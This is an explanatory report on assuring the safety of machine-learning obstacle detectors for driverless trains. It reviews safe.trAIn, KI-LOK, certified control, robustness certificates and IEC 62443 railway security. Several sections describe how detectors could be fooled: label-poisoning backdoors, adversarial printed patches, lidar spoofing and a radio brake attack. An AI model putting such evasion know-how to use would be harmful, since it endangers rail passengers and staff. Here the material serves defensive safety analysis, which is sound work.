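Because a learned detector has no written rules for engineers to check, the project started from a list of what can go wrong with machine learning. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) defines an AI safety concern as an underlying, AI-specific issue that may harm a system's safety. Zeller and Schnitzer took the list from the research literature and adapted it to the train. The safety case has to show that each of the 22 concerns has been dealt with sufficiently.

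The table groups the concerns by the kind of evidence that Zeller and Schnitzer propose.

| Proposed evidence | AI safety concerns |
| --- | --- |
| Measurements of the trained model | Over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness |
| Measurements of the data | Discriminative data bias; inaccurate data labels; insufficient data representation; inappropriate data splitting |
| Reviews and documentation | Inadequate planning of performance requirements; insufficient development documentation; untrustworthy data source; missing data understanding; poor model design choices |
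| Documentation and a user manual | Inappropriate transparency to stakeholders |
| Established software practice | Integration issues |
| Tests on the target hardware or in the field | AI-related hardware issues; operational data issues |
| A new procedure for defining the ODD | Inadequate specification of the ODD |
| Mitigation not demonstrated | Problems with synthetic data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty concerns; data drift |
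| Considered irrelevant to this train | Concept drift |

Meller and colleagues illustrate the method with inaccurate data labels. Suppose the annotators overlook a person standing beside a signal post. The network may then learn to treat similar figures as background. If the test images contain the same mistake, the tests won't reveal the problem.

The team turned this concern into a safety goal, split it into three narrower goals, and set verifiable requirements for each. A requirement might be, to use an invented figure, that no more than 0.5% of the people in the pictures lack a label. The team then chose measures for meeting the requirements. Siemens developed a labelling procedure in which both people and software check the labels. One of the project's data metrics, ECS, compares data points in pairs and can find those that closely resemble their neighbours but have a very different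 label, which may indicate a mistake. The team also studied how much label accuracy affects the model's performance. The results of these checks are the evidence for the safety case.

Setting the threshold is the weakest step in this argument. Counting missing labels is easy, but it is much harder to tell whether a 0.5% rate of missing labels would raise the PFD noticeably or not at all. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that a concern's effect on the safety of the whole system may be unclear, and that experts then have to use their judgement. Röhrig lists the choice of criteria and thresholds among the points on which the argument was not yet convincing.

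Four concerns remained open at the end of the project. The project could not show that results on synthetic data carry over to real data, which is a problem for a safety case that relies on a virtual test field. It had no method for finding corner cases, which are rare and difficult situations within the ODD, and no reliable way to recognise in service a scene unlike anything in the training data. It also did not apply the available methods for detecting data drift, which occurs when conditions on the line move away from those in the training data.

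The fourth open concern is uncertainty, meaning how well the system can estimate when it might be wrong. Meller and colleagues call handling uncertainty a core principle of the architecture, but Zeller and Schnitzer write that the project did not address uncertainty. Perhaps the design passes uncertainty estimates between components, but nobody showed that the estimates are right.

### What the assessors thought

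At the end of the project, the TÜVs examined the safety case as they might examine a real one, but assessed the concept because there was no finished product. Meller and colleagues report that the TÜVs found the approach plausible and comprehensible, with reservations because the system was only a prototype.

In Röhrig's view, the project did not fully prove that its safety measures worked, and he doubts whether the tests were representative and large enough. He also writes that interpretations of heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced the network's decision, depended strongly on the viewer, and that nobody had examined whether the tools used to build the models were reliable. In the summary sheet to the same report, Röhrig and Walter (2025) state that the system's detection performance in tests was insufficient and that this rules out the intended use. Neither Siemens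 Mobility nor TÜV Rheinland gives the recall the system achieved, so outsiders can't tell how far it was from 99%.

Röhrig still considers the basic method promising and thinks it mainly needs to be carried out more thoroughly. That seems fair, since a failed prototype doesn't discredit the method, and exposing an inadequate detector is part of what a safety case is for.

The technical safety report, part of the developer's safety case, has an additional chapter, numbered 2½, on the uncertainties typical of machine learning. It focuses on dangerous errors that testers have found but developers could not correct, often because changing the training would have had unwanted side effects. A developer who discovers a successful attack could face the same difficulty, because retraining the network might leave the weakness in place or replace it with another.

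### Where attacks would fit

Meller and colleagues begin their report with the challenges for AI on the railway, including that such systems must be robust against both disturbances and attacks, but they hardly return to attacks. They mention that ATO-Risk derived minimum requirements for IT security, and they describe a workshop on how EU product law and EU cybersecurity certification might be connected, a question that became redundant with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. They describe no analysis of possible attackers and no attempt to deceive the detector.

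Röhrig reports no security work either. The final report of the Fraunhofer institutes, by Weiß, Drabek and colleagues, has no chapter on it, and when Fraunhofer examined what the project's metrics covered, it used the categories of trustworthiness, explainability and safety performance. Some partner may have done security work without publishing it. But Siemens Mobility led the architecture work and TÜV Rheinland led the requirements work, so one of their reports would probably describe resistance to attack if it had been a substantial part of the safety argument.

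None of the 22 concerns is attack as such, although several of them touch on it.

The concern about untrustworthy data sources comes closest to poisoning. Zeller and Schnitzer would address it with reviews and documentation, which can expose a careless supplier but probably not a backdoor in data from a reputable one. The same concern applies to the foundation models behind the detector for large obstacles, which were trained elsewhere.

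Careful label checks would also catch some poisoning, because an attacker who removes the labels from people in the pictures creates an error that inspectors look for. But the threshold is again a problem. If 10,000 people appear in the training pictures, the invented limit of 0.5% allows 50 missing labels. These may do little harm if they are scattered oversights, but if all 50 unlabelled people wear the same badge, the network might learn to ignore anyone wearing it.

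**Lack of robustness.** Four of the project's 20 metrics deal with robustness, and Meller and colleagues describe tests with changes in weather, noise and brightness and with altered objects. Zeller and Schnitzer use fog and heavy rain to illustrate what robustness means for a train. These tests show how well the detector works in conditions that nobody designed to defeat it. One of the four metrics, robustness certification, could also cover attacks, because a proof that no sufficiently small change to an image alters the output holds even if an attacker makes the change.

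Zeller and Schnitzer exclude concept drift because they assume that obstacles, including humans, will not change significantly during the life of a train. This is reasonable for ordinary obstacles, but an attacker can develop a new kind of obstacle in a few weeks, and can do so in response to the detector.

The project's monitors might help, since one that detects scenes unlike the training data could raise an alarm at a strange pattern on the track, even if nobody had anticipated that attack. However, the project could not demonstrate that such scenes can be detected reliably, and an attacker who knows the monitor can try to design a pattern that also deceives it.

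The development process needs protection too. The project kept its sensor data, annotations, models and training software in a shared store that the partners could access. That is normal for a research project, but a store like this for a train in service would be an obvious target for attackers. Anyone who could change its contents might insert a backdoored model, and if the model passed the tests, safeMLOps would automatically produce an up-to-date safety case for it.

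### Failure rates under attack

How much could attacks change the PFD? Suppose, purely for illustration, that a detector misses 1% of obstacles in ordinary encounters (p = 0.01), so that it just meets the project's target. An attacker has staged 2% of all demands (q = 0.02), and half of the attacks succeed (s = 0.5). Then:

PFD = (1 − q) × p + q × s = 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0198

This is about twice the permitted value. Trains rarely meet dangerous obstacles, so even a few attacks can make up 2% of demands. If a fleet of 50 trains has 50 demands a year, one staged obstacle a year is enough. Improving the detector only in ordinary encounters would not solve the problem. With these figures, attacks alone account for the entire permitted 1%, so the detector would have to detect every ordinary obstacle.

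The result is not a forecast, because q depends on what people decide to do, and someone who has succeeded once may well try again. Engineers can estimate p by testing, and they can estimate the success rate s by building attacks and counting how many work. The safe.trAIn tests were designed to estimate p.

As a second illustration, suppose a train has three detectors, any one of which can trigger the brakes, and each independently misses 1% of obstacles. The probability that all three miss the same obstacle is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The table shows how much of this benefit of redundancy remains under the same assumptions about attacks.

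| Illustrative design | PFD without attacks | PFD with 2% of demands attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One detector, fooled by half of the attacks | 1% | 1.98% |
| Three detectors, all fooled together by half of the attacks | 0.0001% | 1.0001% |
| Three detectors, each fooled independently by half of the attacks | 0.0001% | 0.25% |

In the second row, ordinary misses have practically disappeared, but the PFD is still slightly above the target because of the attacks. The third row is better because the attacker has to succeed three times, with a chance of one in eight. Redundancy therefore helps against attackers too, if the detectors differ in ways that matter to an attack. Even so, the PFD in this row is about 2,500 times the one in a million that the designer calculated.

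The last two rows assume the fusion rule that makes obstacles hardest to hide. If all three detectors had to agree before the train braked, an attacker would need to fool only one. The fusion in safe.trAIn combines strict and lenient rules, so its resistance to attack would depend on which rule applies to each object.

The tests on the parking deck give some reason to think a real train would resemble the third row, since most sticker patterns tuned on two networks failed on the unknown ones in the cars. A printed pattern also shouldn't affect a lidar that measures shape. But an attacker could look for an ordinary object that is too low for the lidar software and too unfamiliar for the camera network. Only tests of the complete system could settle this, and Röhrig's doubts about whether the combination improved even normal performance suggest that safe.trAIn was not close to such tests.

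The 2023 risk study of driverless freight trains proposes three modules, each with two detection channels, and calculates its low risk figures by assuming that they fail independently. Engineers can support that assumption for ordinary errors by using different sensors and algorithms and then checking how often the modules fail on the same images. A safety case that used the calculation would have to limit its claim to ordinary errors and deal with attacks separately.

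### What the cybersecurity agency did

DIN's project page lists the BSI as an associated partner of safe.trAIn but doesn't describe what the agency contributed. Röhrig's list of partners omits the BSI, as does the list by Meller and colleagues, who add that there was no cooperation with bodies outside the group of partners. Associated partners in German research projects usually receive no funding, which would explain why a funding report might omit one. The agency may have advised the project or only followed its progress.

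Neither report attributes any result to the BSI, so its name on the project page is not evidence that anyone with expertise in attacks examined the detector. The three TÜVs' assessment of the concept is not evidence of this either, because the safety argument they assessed did not treat attacks as a separate concern.

### AutomatedTrain does without the learned detector

Siemens Mobility used some of the results, including the work on the ODD, in AutomatedTrain, a project of about €42 million that aims to automate trains' trips out of the depot before service and back afterwards. The project's partners showed their trains at the InnoTrans trade fair in 2026. According to Meller and colleagues, AutomatedTrain detects obstacles entirely without AI.

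This seems to conflict with safe.trAIn's starting premise that conventional technology is not sufficient for the task, but the difference is probably due to speed. The AutomatedTrain vehicle ran at up to 40 km/h on these trips. A train that brakes like the Dutch one needs about 67 m to stop from that speed, roughly a quarter of the distance it needs from 80 km/h. At the shorter distance, a lidar and a written rule, such as braking for anything of a certain height between the rails, may be good enough. A regional train at full speed has to recognise a person much farther away, where the lidar returns few points.

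Avoiding machine learning also rules out data poisoning and patterns designed to fool a neural network. Engineers can read the rule and work out which objects it will miss, but so can an attacker who obtains it.

The sensors remain exposed to manipulation. The project's requirement to protect them is more explicit than anything in the safe.trAIn list of concerns, but it does not show that they are protected. The lasers and mirrors that deceived lidars in experiments on road vehicles falsify the distance measurements, so they could mislead a conventional detector too. A false echo between the rails would stop the train. If a mirror directed the beams away from a real obstacle, the rule would not trigger braking.

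## KI-LOK: testing and proving the robustness of train perception

A fast train on an open line probably still needs a learned detector, so engineers need ways to test one and, if possible, prove some of its properties. The German project KI-LOK tried to do both. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *AI locomotive systems*, it aimed to develop new procedures for safeguarding and certifying AI in safety-critical railway technology. The project ran from April 2021 to September 2024, funded by the federal economics ministry. The partners were the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, the companies ITPower Solutions and neurocat, and Thales Deutschland, whose rail business now belongs to Hitachi.

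Thales provided two functions to test. One detects objects in the space the train needs to pass through, and the other works out the train's position from camera images.

The Düsseldorf team soon gave up on proving that obstacle detection works because, as Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024) explain in *KI-LOK Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb*, nobody can define correct detection mathematically. The team built a formal model only of the software around the network, including the braking decision, and used tests and robustness checks for the network itself. ITPower's summary in *KI-LOK* similarly states that formal methods for the network "turned out not to be effective".

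### Generating tests from a description of the line

Fraunhofer FOKUS and ITPower generated their tests from an ontology, a machine-readable description of everything a train might encounter within its ODD and how these things relate. For example, a person has a position, a direction, a speed and clothing, which may be plain, checked, flowered or camouflaged. The partners added probabilities so the software can estimate how often a combination of conditions occurs in service.

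Testing every combination of property values would take far too long, since ten properties with four possible values each give more than a million combinations. The project used N-wise testing, which only requires that every combination of values for any N properties appears in at least one test, where N is a small number such as two. With N = 2, a few dozen tests are enough in this example.

A simulator called Perception-Lab then turns each test into images. It can vary the time of day, rain, snow, fog and dust, and place trees, people or cars on the track. Because the simulator creates the scene, it can label every pixel correctly and check the detector's output automatically. The results can guide a search in which the software changes the scene step by step towards conditions where the detector fails.

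*KI-LOK Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb* (Großmann, Kharma et al., 2024), the final report of Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes tests of Hitachi's perception system and of adapted versions of YOLO, a widely used object detector. Tests in a simulator exposed misread signals, detections of lamps that did not exist, and a general breakdown of detection under certain lighting. The report gives no error rates for these tests. It treats the simulated images as suitable because networks trained on real images could process them, which is weaker evidence than showing that failures in the simulator also occur on a real line.

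According to Leuschel and colleagues, the method gives the expected frequency of errors in service, provided that the test data are representative. This condition is reasonable for weather, but an attack has no natural frequency to put into the ontology. The ontology includes camouflaged clothing because people wear it. A coat pattern tuned to one detector would be so rare that a test plan weighted by probability would hardly ever select it.

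### A shunting signal, from specification to verdict

The project's most complete example is detecting signals for shunting, which means moving trains around a yard. The signs Sh0, Sh1 and Wn7 each show two semicircles and differ only in their angle. Sh0 means stop, and the other two allow the train to proceed. A detector that mistakes Sh0 for Sh1 could send the train past a stop signal.

*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) gives a specification for the three signs. The image must contain two separate shapes of similar area and angle, each within certain size limits. The angle must be within 18° of 0° for Sh0, 45° for Sh1 and 90° for Wn7. These ranges do not overlap, so the same pair of shapes can't pass as two different signs.

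A small program checks this specification while the train is running. The neural network marks a sign in the image and classifies it. The checker then traces the outlines inside the marked area, measures their angles and rejects the detection if they do not match the specification. The checker is conventional software, so engineers could in principle verify it by established methods, although the prototype was not verified. In this arrangement, known as certified control, the network can remain unverified.

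There were too few labelled railway images for a test, so the researchers pasted signs into footage filmed from drivers' cabs and altered them with noise, blur, scaling, flips and changes in brightness. They tested three sizes of YOLO network on 28,283 images containing 43,638 signs.

| Network size | False detections without checker | False detections with checker | Signs found without checker | Signs found with checker |
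| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.2 million parameters | 4,597 | 2 | 58% | 50% |
| 11.2 million parameters | 3,545 | 3 | 61% | 52% |
| 25.9 million parameters | 5,944 | 0 | 52% | 47% |

The checker removed almost all false detections. It also rejected some correct ones and cannot recover signs the network missed, so about half of the signs went undetected. The Düsseldorf team wanted a detector that made mistakes for the safeguards to catch, so it did not try to build an excellent one. These figures therefore test the safeguards and are weak evidence of what a commercial product could achieve.

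The team next examined how such errors would affect a train. It had described the shunting yard and the train's control software in B, a formal language based on logic and set theory. It then used a model checker, a program that explores all the states a model can reach. For simplified versions of the model, the checker proved that a train never gets into a dangerous situation if it correctly detects the course of the track and all signals, switches and obstacles before each movement. The full model had too many states to check this way.

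The proof assumes perfect detection. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems* (Gruteser, Roßbach et al., 2024) replaces that assumption with the real network. At each step, the simulation picks a photograph that matches the train's position and the state of the signals, and the network's output determines what the simulated train does next. The paper also adds a safety shield, a rule based on a map of the signals, which ignores detected signals that are not on the map and stops the train if the network misses one that is.

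The team ran 500 simulations of each set-up. The table leaves out one variant without the shield, in which the train hardly moved.

| Set-up | Distance travelled, in model units | Runs without a dangerous situation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network alone | 6.4 | 100% |
| With checker | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| With shield | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| With shield, and a checker that ignores stop signals | 247.0 | 80.4% |
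| With shield and checker | 216.8 | 63.0% |

With the network alone, the train caused no dangerous situations, but only because it stopped at the first stop signal the network falsely detected and stayed there. Among the set-ups in which the train made progress, the best still led to a dangerous situation in 17% of runs, so the function failed its test by any reasonable standard.

Adding the checker to the shield worsened the results, which surprised the researchers. They traced the problem to signals that changed as the train approached. The network first correctly detects a proceed signal, so the shield allows the train to proceed. The signal then switches to stop, but the checker wrongly rejects the new detection and the train drives on. With 500 runs for each set-up, the drop from 82.8% to 63.0% is far too large to be due to chance.

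Leuschel and colleagues are more positive in the final report, writing that the two safeguards clearly increase the distance the train covers safely and that the shield reduces the effect of wrongly rejected signs. The simulations do not support the second claim, because with the checker on, the share of safe runs was practically the same with and without the shield.

The shield would still be useful against some attackers, since the train should stop if a signal is completely hidden from the start. But an attacker might also be able to exploit the failure that the team found. Someone could smear mud across the semicircles of a stop signal so that the checker can't trace them, without having to fool the neural network. The team did not test this, and the attacker would need the signal to change at the right moment.

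The approach is also hard to extend. It works for these signs because simple geometry describes them, but Leuschel and colleagues consider it unpromising for most other signs and objects. A person on the track, for example, can stand, crouch or lie down, in any clothing.

### Random changes, searches and proofs

For obstacles, the evidence therefore has to come from the network's own robustness. The simplest such evidence comes from testing the network on randomly changed images. ITPower worked on metamorphic testing, in which software blurs an image, changes the light or simulates a lens error without changing the correct label. If the detector passes 3,000 random variations without an error, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand such variations would cause one. This helps to estimate the effects of vibration or a dirty lens, but not of a deliberate attack.

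A search for the worst input comes closer to what an attacker does. The Lamarr Institute, a German AI research centre, says such attacks try to cause a misclassification while changing the data as little as possible. Its example is an attack on a classifier of German traffic signs that needs no access to the network's internals. A successful search proves that a weakness exists, but a search may fail either because the network is robust or because the search was too weak.

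KI-LOK did some work of this kind, unlike safe.trAIn as far as its reports show. Computers on trains often need compressed networks, which store their numbers with fewer bits. Fraunhofer FOKUS examined whether an attack designed on one compressed network also works on another. Großmann and colleagues report that compression made attacks transfer less well, but that certain types of attack could offset this. Operators should therefore not rely on compression as a defence.

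A proof would cover every possible change within a stated limit, including those that no search has tried. To state this precisely, let f be the network, x an image that it classifies correctly, and ε the permitted distance. The network is locally robust at x if:

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The expression ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two images. One common measure is the largest change to any single colour value. Another, the L2 norm, squares all the changes, adds them up and takes the square root, so one large change can count as much as many small ones.

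Exact verification algorithms translate the network into equations and inequalities, then look for an image that is within the permitted distance of the original and changes the network's answer. They find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time. They often run out of time because many networks are built from units that are either on or off. If the permitted changes could switch 300 of these units either way, there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations. A good algorithm can rule out most of them in large groups, but the difficulty grows quickly with the size of the network and of the permitted change. Faster methods calculate a range for each unit's output, but the ranges widen from layer to layer and often become too wide to prove anything.

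### A certificate by randomized smoothing

Fraunhofer FOKUS looked at several verification methods and applied one of them, randomized smoothing, which avoids analysing the inside of the network. Software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and lets the network classify all of them. The most frequent answer becomes the result. If that answer is far more frequent than any other, a small change to the original image cannot alter the result.

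Let σ be the strength of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The winning label is then certain to stay the same for every change with an L2 norm smaller than:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Suppose σ is 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, and 99% of the noisy copies show a person while 1% show background. Then:

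R = 0.25 × (2.326 − (−2.326)) ≈ 1.16

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads a change of norm 1.16 evenly over all of them, each value changes by 0.003. This is less than one of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, so nobody would notice it.

A printed patch looks quite different to the formula. If it covers 50 × 50 pixels and changes every colour value by 0.5, its norm is:

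0.5 × √(50 × 50 × 3) ≈ 43

This is about 37 times the certified radius. At this noise level, the certificate covers a change to one pixel but not to two, so it would not cover even a patch so far away that it fills only a few pixels. More noise would enlarge the radius, but reaching 43 with the same vote would require a σ of nearly 19, which would completely obscure the image.

The certificate is also slow to compute, because the true value of pA is unknown and the software has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. Even if every copy gets the same label, it takes 688 copies to show with 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 99%. Roßbach and Leuschel's YOLO networks need 2 to 8 milliseconds per image, so 688 copies would take between 1.4 and 5.5 seconds if processed one after another, far longer than the tenth of a second between the Dutch test train's images. Faster hardware and parallel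 processing would help. The train could also use fewer copies for an ordinary decision, but it must still use the voting version of the network, because the proof does not apply to the original.

The proof also applies to one image at a time. Großmann and colleagues stress that test images can only provide an estimate of a network's robustness on all the images it will encounter, so the result depends on how good the test set is. If the network misses the person in an image, a certificate guarantees only that it will still miss them after small changes to that image.

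### Certificates for patches

A certificate against patches has to limit the area of the change instead of its strength. The attacker may fill a square of a given size, anywhere in the image, with any pattern.

One way to prove robustness against an adversarial patch is to show the network only a narrow vertical band of the image at a time. The network classifies each band separately, and each classification counts as one vote. An image 224 pixels wide has 224 overlapping bands if they wrap around at the edge. If each band is 21 pixels wide, a patch 50 pixels wide can touch at most 50 + 21 − 1 = 70 of them. At worst, the patch switches all 70 votes from the winning label to the runner-up, so the winner is safe if it leads by more than 140 votes. If only two labels receive votes, the winner needs at least 183 of the 224.

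This guarantee covers printed patterns, whatever is on them, so it is much more relevant to a railway than the certificate for tiny changes. But the network must run 224 times per image, each time on a strip less than a tenth of the image's width. A person between the rails may be hard to recognise in such a narrow strip, so the detector is likely to make more mistakes in ordinary service. Other methods of certifying against patches mask parts of the image and check whether the answer stays the same. They leave more of the scene visible but also require many runs.

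The limit on patch size is also a problem on a moving train, because a printed patch fills more of the image as the train approaches. A patch that is 50 pixels wide at a distance of 50 m is 92 pixels wide at about 27 m. It then touches 112 of the 224 bands, and even a unanimous vote can no longer be certified. The guarantee would also fail if the attacker used two patches, unless the proof had allowed for both. It does not cover unfamiliar objects that the network would miss even without a patch.

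### Detectors and track maps

Most of this theory is about classification, where the network gives one label for a whole image. For classifiers, size alone is a poor guide to what can be verified. In 2022 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the problems allowed only a single pixel to change. KI-LOK's YOLO networks were much smaller, yet Gruteser and colleagues considered them difficult to verify with formal methods alone, and wrote in late 2024 that verification was still hard to scale to large networks in practice.

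Robustness is harder to prove for an object detector because it outputs a varying number of boxes. Engineers first have to decide what counts as the same output. Moving a box by two pixels is probably harmless, unless that wrongly puts a person outside the rails. The proof also has to cover the software that removes duplicate boxes. Smoothing can be adapted, for instance by taking the median position of a box over the noisy copies, but then it only guarantees that the box stays within a range of positions. For a train, every position in that range would have to lead to the same braking decision.

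In segmentation, the network labels every pixel, for example as rail, vegetation or sky. A certificate for the whole image has to combine separate statements about perhaps a million pixels, and the statistics have to allow for an error in any of them. Fraunhofer FOKUS tried a version of randomized smoothing made for segmentation. It labels a pixel only if the share of noisy copies that agree reaches a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, values chosen here for illustration, the certified radius would be about 0.17, a seventh of the one calculated above.

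The experiments used two railway datasets, RailSem19 and Comic-Train. On RailSem19, which contains real pictures taken from trains, accuracy fell moderately as the team demanded stronger guarantees, and the network labelled the rails more reliably than the rest of the scene. On Comic-Train, accuracy dropped below 20% even at very low values of τ, and the network abstained from labelling almost 100% of pixels. Both railway networks abstained more often than a reference network for city streets. Großmann and colleagues conclude that the method is applicable in principle, but they worry that the certified radii are too small or the abstentions too frequent.

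A track detector that leaves most of the image unlabelled would be useless on a train, because the software would have to slow or stop the train when labels were missing. Even the better result was for locating the rails, not for detecting whether somebody was standing on them.

Germany's Cyberagentur, a federal agency that funds security research, still treats verification as a research problem. Its *AI training under fire* (2026) lists formally verifying that models are correct and robust as one of five research areas in a €25 million programme. The programme's intended uses include energy, health and communications systems. A rail developer who needs evidence now can certify that a model is robust to small changes in selected images, but will have to rely mainly on searching for attacks and testing the complete train to assess the risk from an adversarial patch beside the track.

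## How European law and standards secure a train

European railways have a standard method for protecting trains against attackers. It comes from IEC 62443, an international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, and CLC/TS 50701, a European technical specification that adapts the series to railways. Both deal mainly with attackers who try to get into computers and networks. The method can therefore protect a learned detector's software, but it does not establish whether a printed pattern beside the track can fool the detector.

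### Zones, conduits and security levels

Engineers first decide where the system they are examining begins and ends, and what harm an attacker could do by controlling it. They then divide it into zones, groups of devices with similar security needs. Data may pass between zones only through defined connections called conduits. The brakes and the passenger Wi-Fi, for instance, belong in different zones so that a hacked phone can't send messages to the brake controller.

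Drawing zone boundaries takes judgement. The *Security Guideline* (2023), a joint document from the European railway initiatives EULYNX, EUG, RCA and OCORA, gained more detail on zones in 2022, and its editors reworked that detail a little over a year later.

The engineers next choose a target security level for each zone and conduit. The level describes the attacker that the zone should withstand.

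| Security level | Attacker |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Someone who breaks a rule casually or by accident |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | A deliberate attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems |
| 4 | The same, but with extensive resources and strong motivation |

These security levels are easy to confuse with safety integrity levels. SIL 2, the target in safe.trAIn, corresponds to a range of failure probabilities, but a security level does not, so engineers cannot put "level 3" into the formula for the probability of failure on demand.

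Strictly speaking, each zone has seven levels, one for each group of requirements: authentication, control over what users may do, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, response to incidents, and availability. If Tᵢ is the target for group i and Aᵢ is the level the finished zone achieves, the zone meets its target when:

Aᵢ ≥ Tᵢ for every i from 1 to 7

As an invented example, a brake controller might have the targets (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3). The fourth number is low because it matters little if an outsider can read the brake pressure. The finished zone would miss its target if it reached only level 2 in authentication, even if it reached level 3 in every other group.

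IEC 62443 lists the measures that each security level requires, such as individual user accounts, signed messages and event logs. Where old equipment can't support a measure, engineers may compensate with another, such as a locked cabinet. They record the results in a cybersecurity case and hand it to the safety team. The safety case can then rely on claims such as "nobody can alter a message on its way to the brake controller". The safety team has to tell the security engineers which failures would be dangerous. The *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety*, from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, gives guidance on combining the two disciplines.

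Operators can write the method into their contracts. The International Association of Public Transport (UITP, 2023) gives a worked example of buying a metro signalling system.

A worldwide railway standard, IEC 63452, should eventually succeed TS 50701. The trade magazine Global Railway Review called the new standard "forthcoming" in February 2026. Work on it was apparently still going on in June 2026, when Jorge Aldegunde of the certification company DNV described his firm as part of the project team in a Help Net Security interview, *Where IT meets OT and railway cybersecurity gets harder*.

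### Applying the method to an obstacle detector

Suppose a driverless train has a camera, a computer that runs the learned detector, and a brake controller. Engineers could put each in its own zone and add a fourth zone for the maintenance gateway, through which software updates arrive. They would then have three conduits between the zones to protect.

The first carries images from the camera to the detector. The camera adds a cryptographic code to each image, so nobody can plug in a device that plays back footage of an empty track.

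The controller accepts only a few kinds of message on the second conduit, which runs from the detector to the brakes. Each message has a running number and a code that proves where it came from, so an intruder cannot record a "track clear" message and reuse it later. If the messages stop, the train brakes.

The third runs from the gateway to the detector. The detector's computer installs a new model only if the file has the developer's digital signature.

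The table gives a rough judgement of how well such measures deal with different attacks.

| Attack | Main protection | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An intruder on the train's network deletes a person from the list of obstacles | Separate zones, authenticated messages | Good |
| Someone swaps the model file during an update | Digital signature | Good, unless the attacker can also sign files |
| Someone feeds recorded images into the camera cable | Authenticated images, locked equipment | Good |
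| A contractor poisons the training data | Access controls and records at the developer | Partial |
| A model from an outside supplier contains a backdoor | Checks on the supplier | Weak |
| A laser creates false lidar echoes | None in the network | Open |
| Someone puts a printed pattern or an unfamiliar object on the track | None in the network | Open |

The signature on a model file proves who released it but doesn't show what the network learned, so a developer who unknowingly trains a model with a backdoor will sign it like any other.

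In the last row, the attack succeeds even though all the protections work, because they check the messages and not the scene. Raising the camera link from level 2 to level 4 would not stop the attack, because the attacker does not tamper with the link.

The input validation requirement in IEC 62443 might help, because it says a control system must check the content of any input that directly affects what it does. A strict assessor could interpret this as requiring the train to compare the camera image with lidar data or a map of the line. But the requirement is mainly about malformed messages and values outside the permitted range, and it includes no method for judging whether a scene is genuine.

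### Between the safety team and the security team

The method depends on the list of threats that engineers start with, and neither IEC 62443 nor TS 50701 prescribes one. In *OT-Security*, Feistle, Kursawe and colleagues (2024) tried to provide one for rail vehicles. They collected more than 200 deliberate threats from existing lists and merged the duplicates, which left 125. They then removed 53 that were irrelevant to a rail vehicle, were special cases of other threats, or fell outside the security of operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment). They give jamming a radio link as an example of this last category.

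The remaining 72 threats fall into four stages: gathering information, gaining access, installing malicious software and causing damage. Feistle and colleagues left out accidental threats, since safety engineers already deal with those.

Under this scheme, both teams could follow their own procedures correctly and still leave a staged scene out of their analyses. A safety engineer can leave it to the security team because it is deliberate. The security team could exclude it, as with radio jamming, because the attacker doesn't have to enter the train's systems. The standards let engineers add staged scenes to the list and agree who will deal with them, but don't clearly require them to.

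The hand-over to the safety case is harder. EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a discussion note from the French rail safety authority, explains that European law lets applicants show that a risk is acceptable in three ways: following recognised rules, comparing their system with a similar one already in service, or estimating the risk explicitly. In October 2023, EPSF found no requirements for machine learning in the French interoperability specifications or national rules. There is also no similar driverless train on an open line to compare with, so applicants are left with estimating the risk explicitly.

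Such an estimate depends on frequency as much as severity. If the failure of a technical function could directly cause a catastrophic accident, the European design target is at most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous running. For critical accidents, the less severe category, the target is at most 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. An applicant may use a less strict target after showing that the existing level of safety will not fall.

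Nobody can measure an hourly rate for attacks as engineers do for failures of worn relays. For break-ins, safety engineers can instead assume that the security measures work and ask the security team to justify that assumption. They can't do this for a staged scene if no security measure protects against it.

### A stop command that anyone could send

The August 2023 radio attack on Polish trains shows why conventional security still comes first. The trains' analogue radio system had an emergency function that braked a train automatically when it received a certain sequence of three tones. The attackers transmitted the tones, and about 20 trains stopped near Szczecin. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, told *Wired* that the radio equipment cost as little as $30.

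In IEC 62443 terms, the radio link is an unprotected conduit between anyone with a transmitter and the brakes. A competent analysis would find this weakness quickly, but fixing it takes longer because a manufacturer can't add authentication to one train while the trackside transmitters and all the other trains still use the old tones. The link also lacked authentication for a reason, so that a driver or dispatcher who saw danger could stop every nearby train within seconds, without the delay of a login.

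An attacker who only wants to disrupt a railway has little reason to spend weeks tuning a pattern against a neural network when a cheap radio can do that. Adversarial patterns are more of a concern when the attacker wants the train to keep going.

### What the TÜV SÜD certificate covers

According to the same report in Global Railway Review, Siemens Mobility has renewed TÜV SÜD's certification of its Train Blueprint Architecture under IEC 62443. The certification, the company's third in a row, now covers the entire vehicle, including automatic train control. Audits under the standard also cover staff, company policies and procedures.

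The wider scope is an improvement. An attacker who gets into one part of a train will try to move to another, so a certificate that left out train control would omit the most important target.

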